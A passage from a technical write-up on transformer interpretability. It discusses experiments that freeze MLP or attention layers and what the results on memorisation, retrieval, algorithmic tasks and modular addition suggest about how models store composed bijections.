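Freezing the MLPs hurt memorisation most and had almost no effect on retrieval. Fixing the attention map greatly reduced performance on retrieval and hurt memorisation less. These results agree well with the idea that attention routes information and MLPs store it.

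Attention still contributed to memorisation. Freezing only the queries and keys reduced accuracy by 31 percentage points, although it removed just 8% of the trainable parameters. Dong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of layer collaborate. Frozen-MLP had only half as many trainable parameters as the standard model, which makes the comparison between them less even. Storage per parameter corrects for this, and it was still about 60% lower in Frozen-MLP. (The paper's text swaps the storage figures for Frozen-MLP and Frozen-QK, but those in its table match the accuracies.) The standard model reached 100% accuracy, so it might have been able to store more than 2.98 bits per parameter.

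On algorithmic tasks, the two models with restricted attention, Frozen-QK and MixiT, both scored 100% on adding ten-digit numbers and on addition modulo 599, and slightly outperformed the standard model at checking whether parentheses were balanced. With tuned settings, they also reached 100% on memorisation, so their lower scores in the table reflect a limit on capacity at one model size. Dong and colleagues give no Frozen-MLP results for the algorithmic tasks.

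#### Frozen MLPs on modular addition

*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports tests of small transformers with either attention or the MLP frozen. On modular addition, models with a standard MLP reached 100% with attention frozen but averaged 3.9% over five runs with the MLP frozen. They scored 100% in both conditions on a task called add-7, which presumably adds 7 to a given number.

The difference fits the earlier argument about sums, since a linear map is enough for adding 7 but not for modular addition with two varying numbers. A frozen MLP is still nonlinear, but the rest of the model apparently couldn't use its random features well enough. The result depends on the type of MLP. With a gated MLP, which multiplies two linear functions of its input, the frozen version averaged 58.5% with a standard deviation of 46.4 points, so some runs must have done far better than others. Dong and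 colleagues used gated MLPs, so it is hard to predict how their Frozen-MLP model would have done on modular addition.

#### How far this bears on composed bijections

None of these experiments tested chains of stored bijections. Memorisation resembles a single table lookup. The k-hop task resembles a chain of steps, but its links are all in the prompt. Modular addition comes closest to applying a bijection that an operator selects, although it follows a rule that random bijections lack.

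Freezing also tests something different from ablation. A frozen layer still operates, and the rest of the model can learn to use it. Dong and colleagues found that Frozen-QK developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, even though its query and key weights never changed. A model that succeeds with a frozen layer might therefore still depend on that layer. A failure shows that the layer has to learn in that set-up, but not what it does in an ordinary model where everything can learn.

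Researchers could apply the same method to the one-layer model of Ramesh and colleagues. If its MLP has to learn the table, freezing it should greatly reduce accuracy on bijections. Replacing the attention map with the fixed average map from the trained model should reduce accuracy only a little, because attention needs to read from the same positions for every bijection. For rearrangements, a fixed map could work only if it passed every data token separately to the MLP, which then chose between them.
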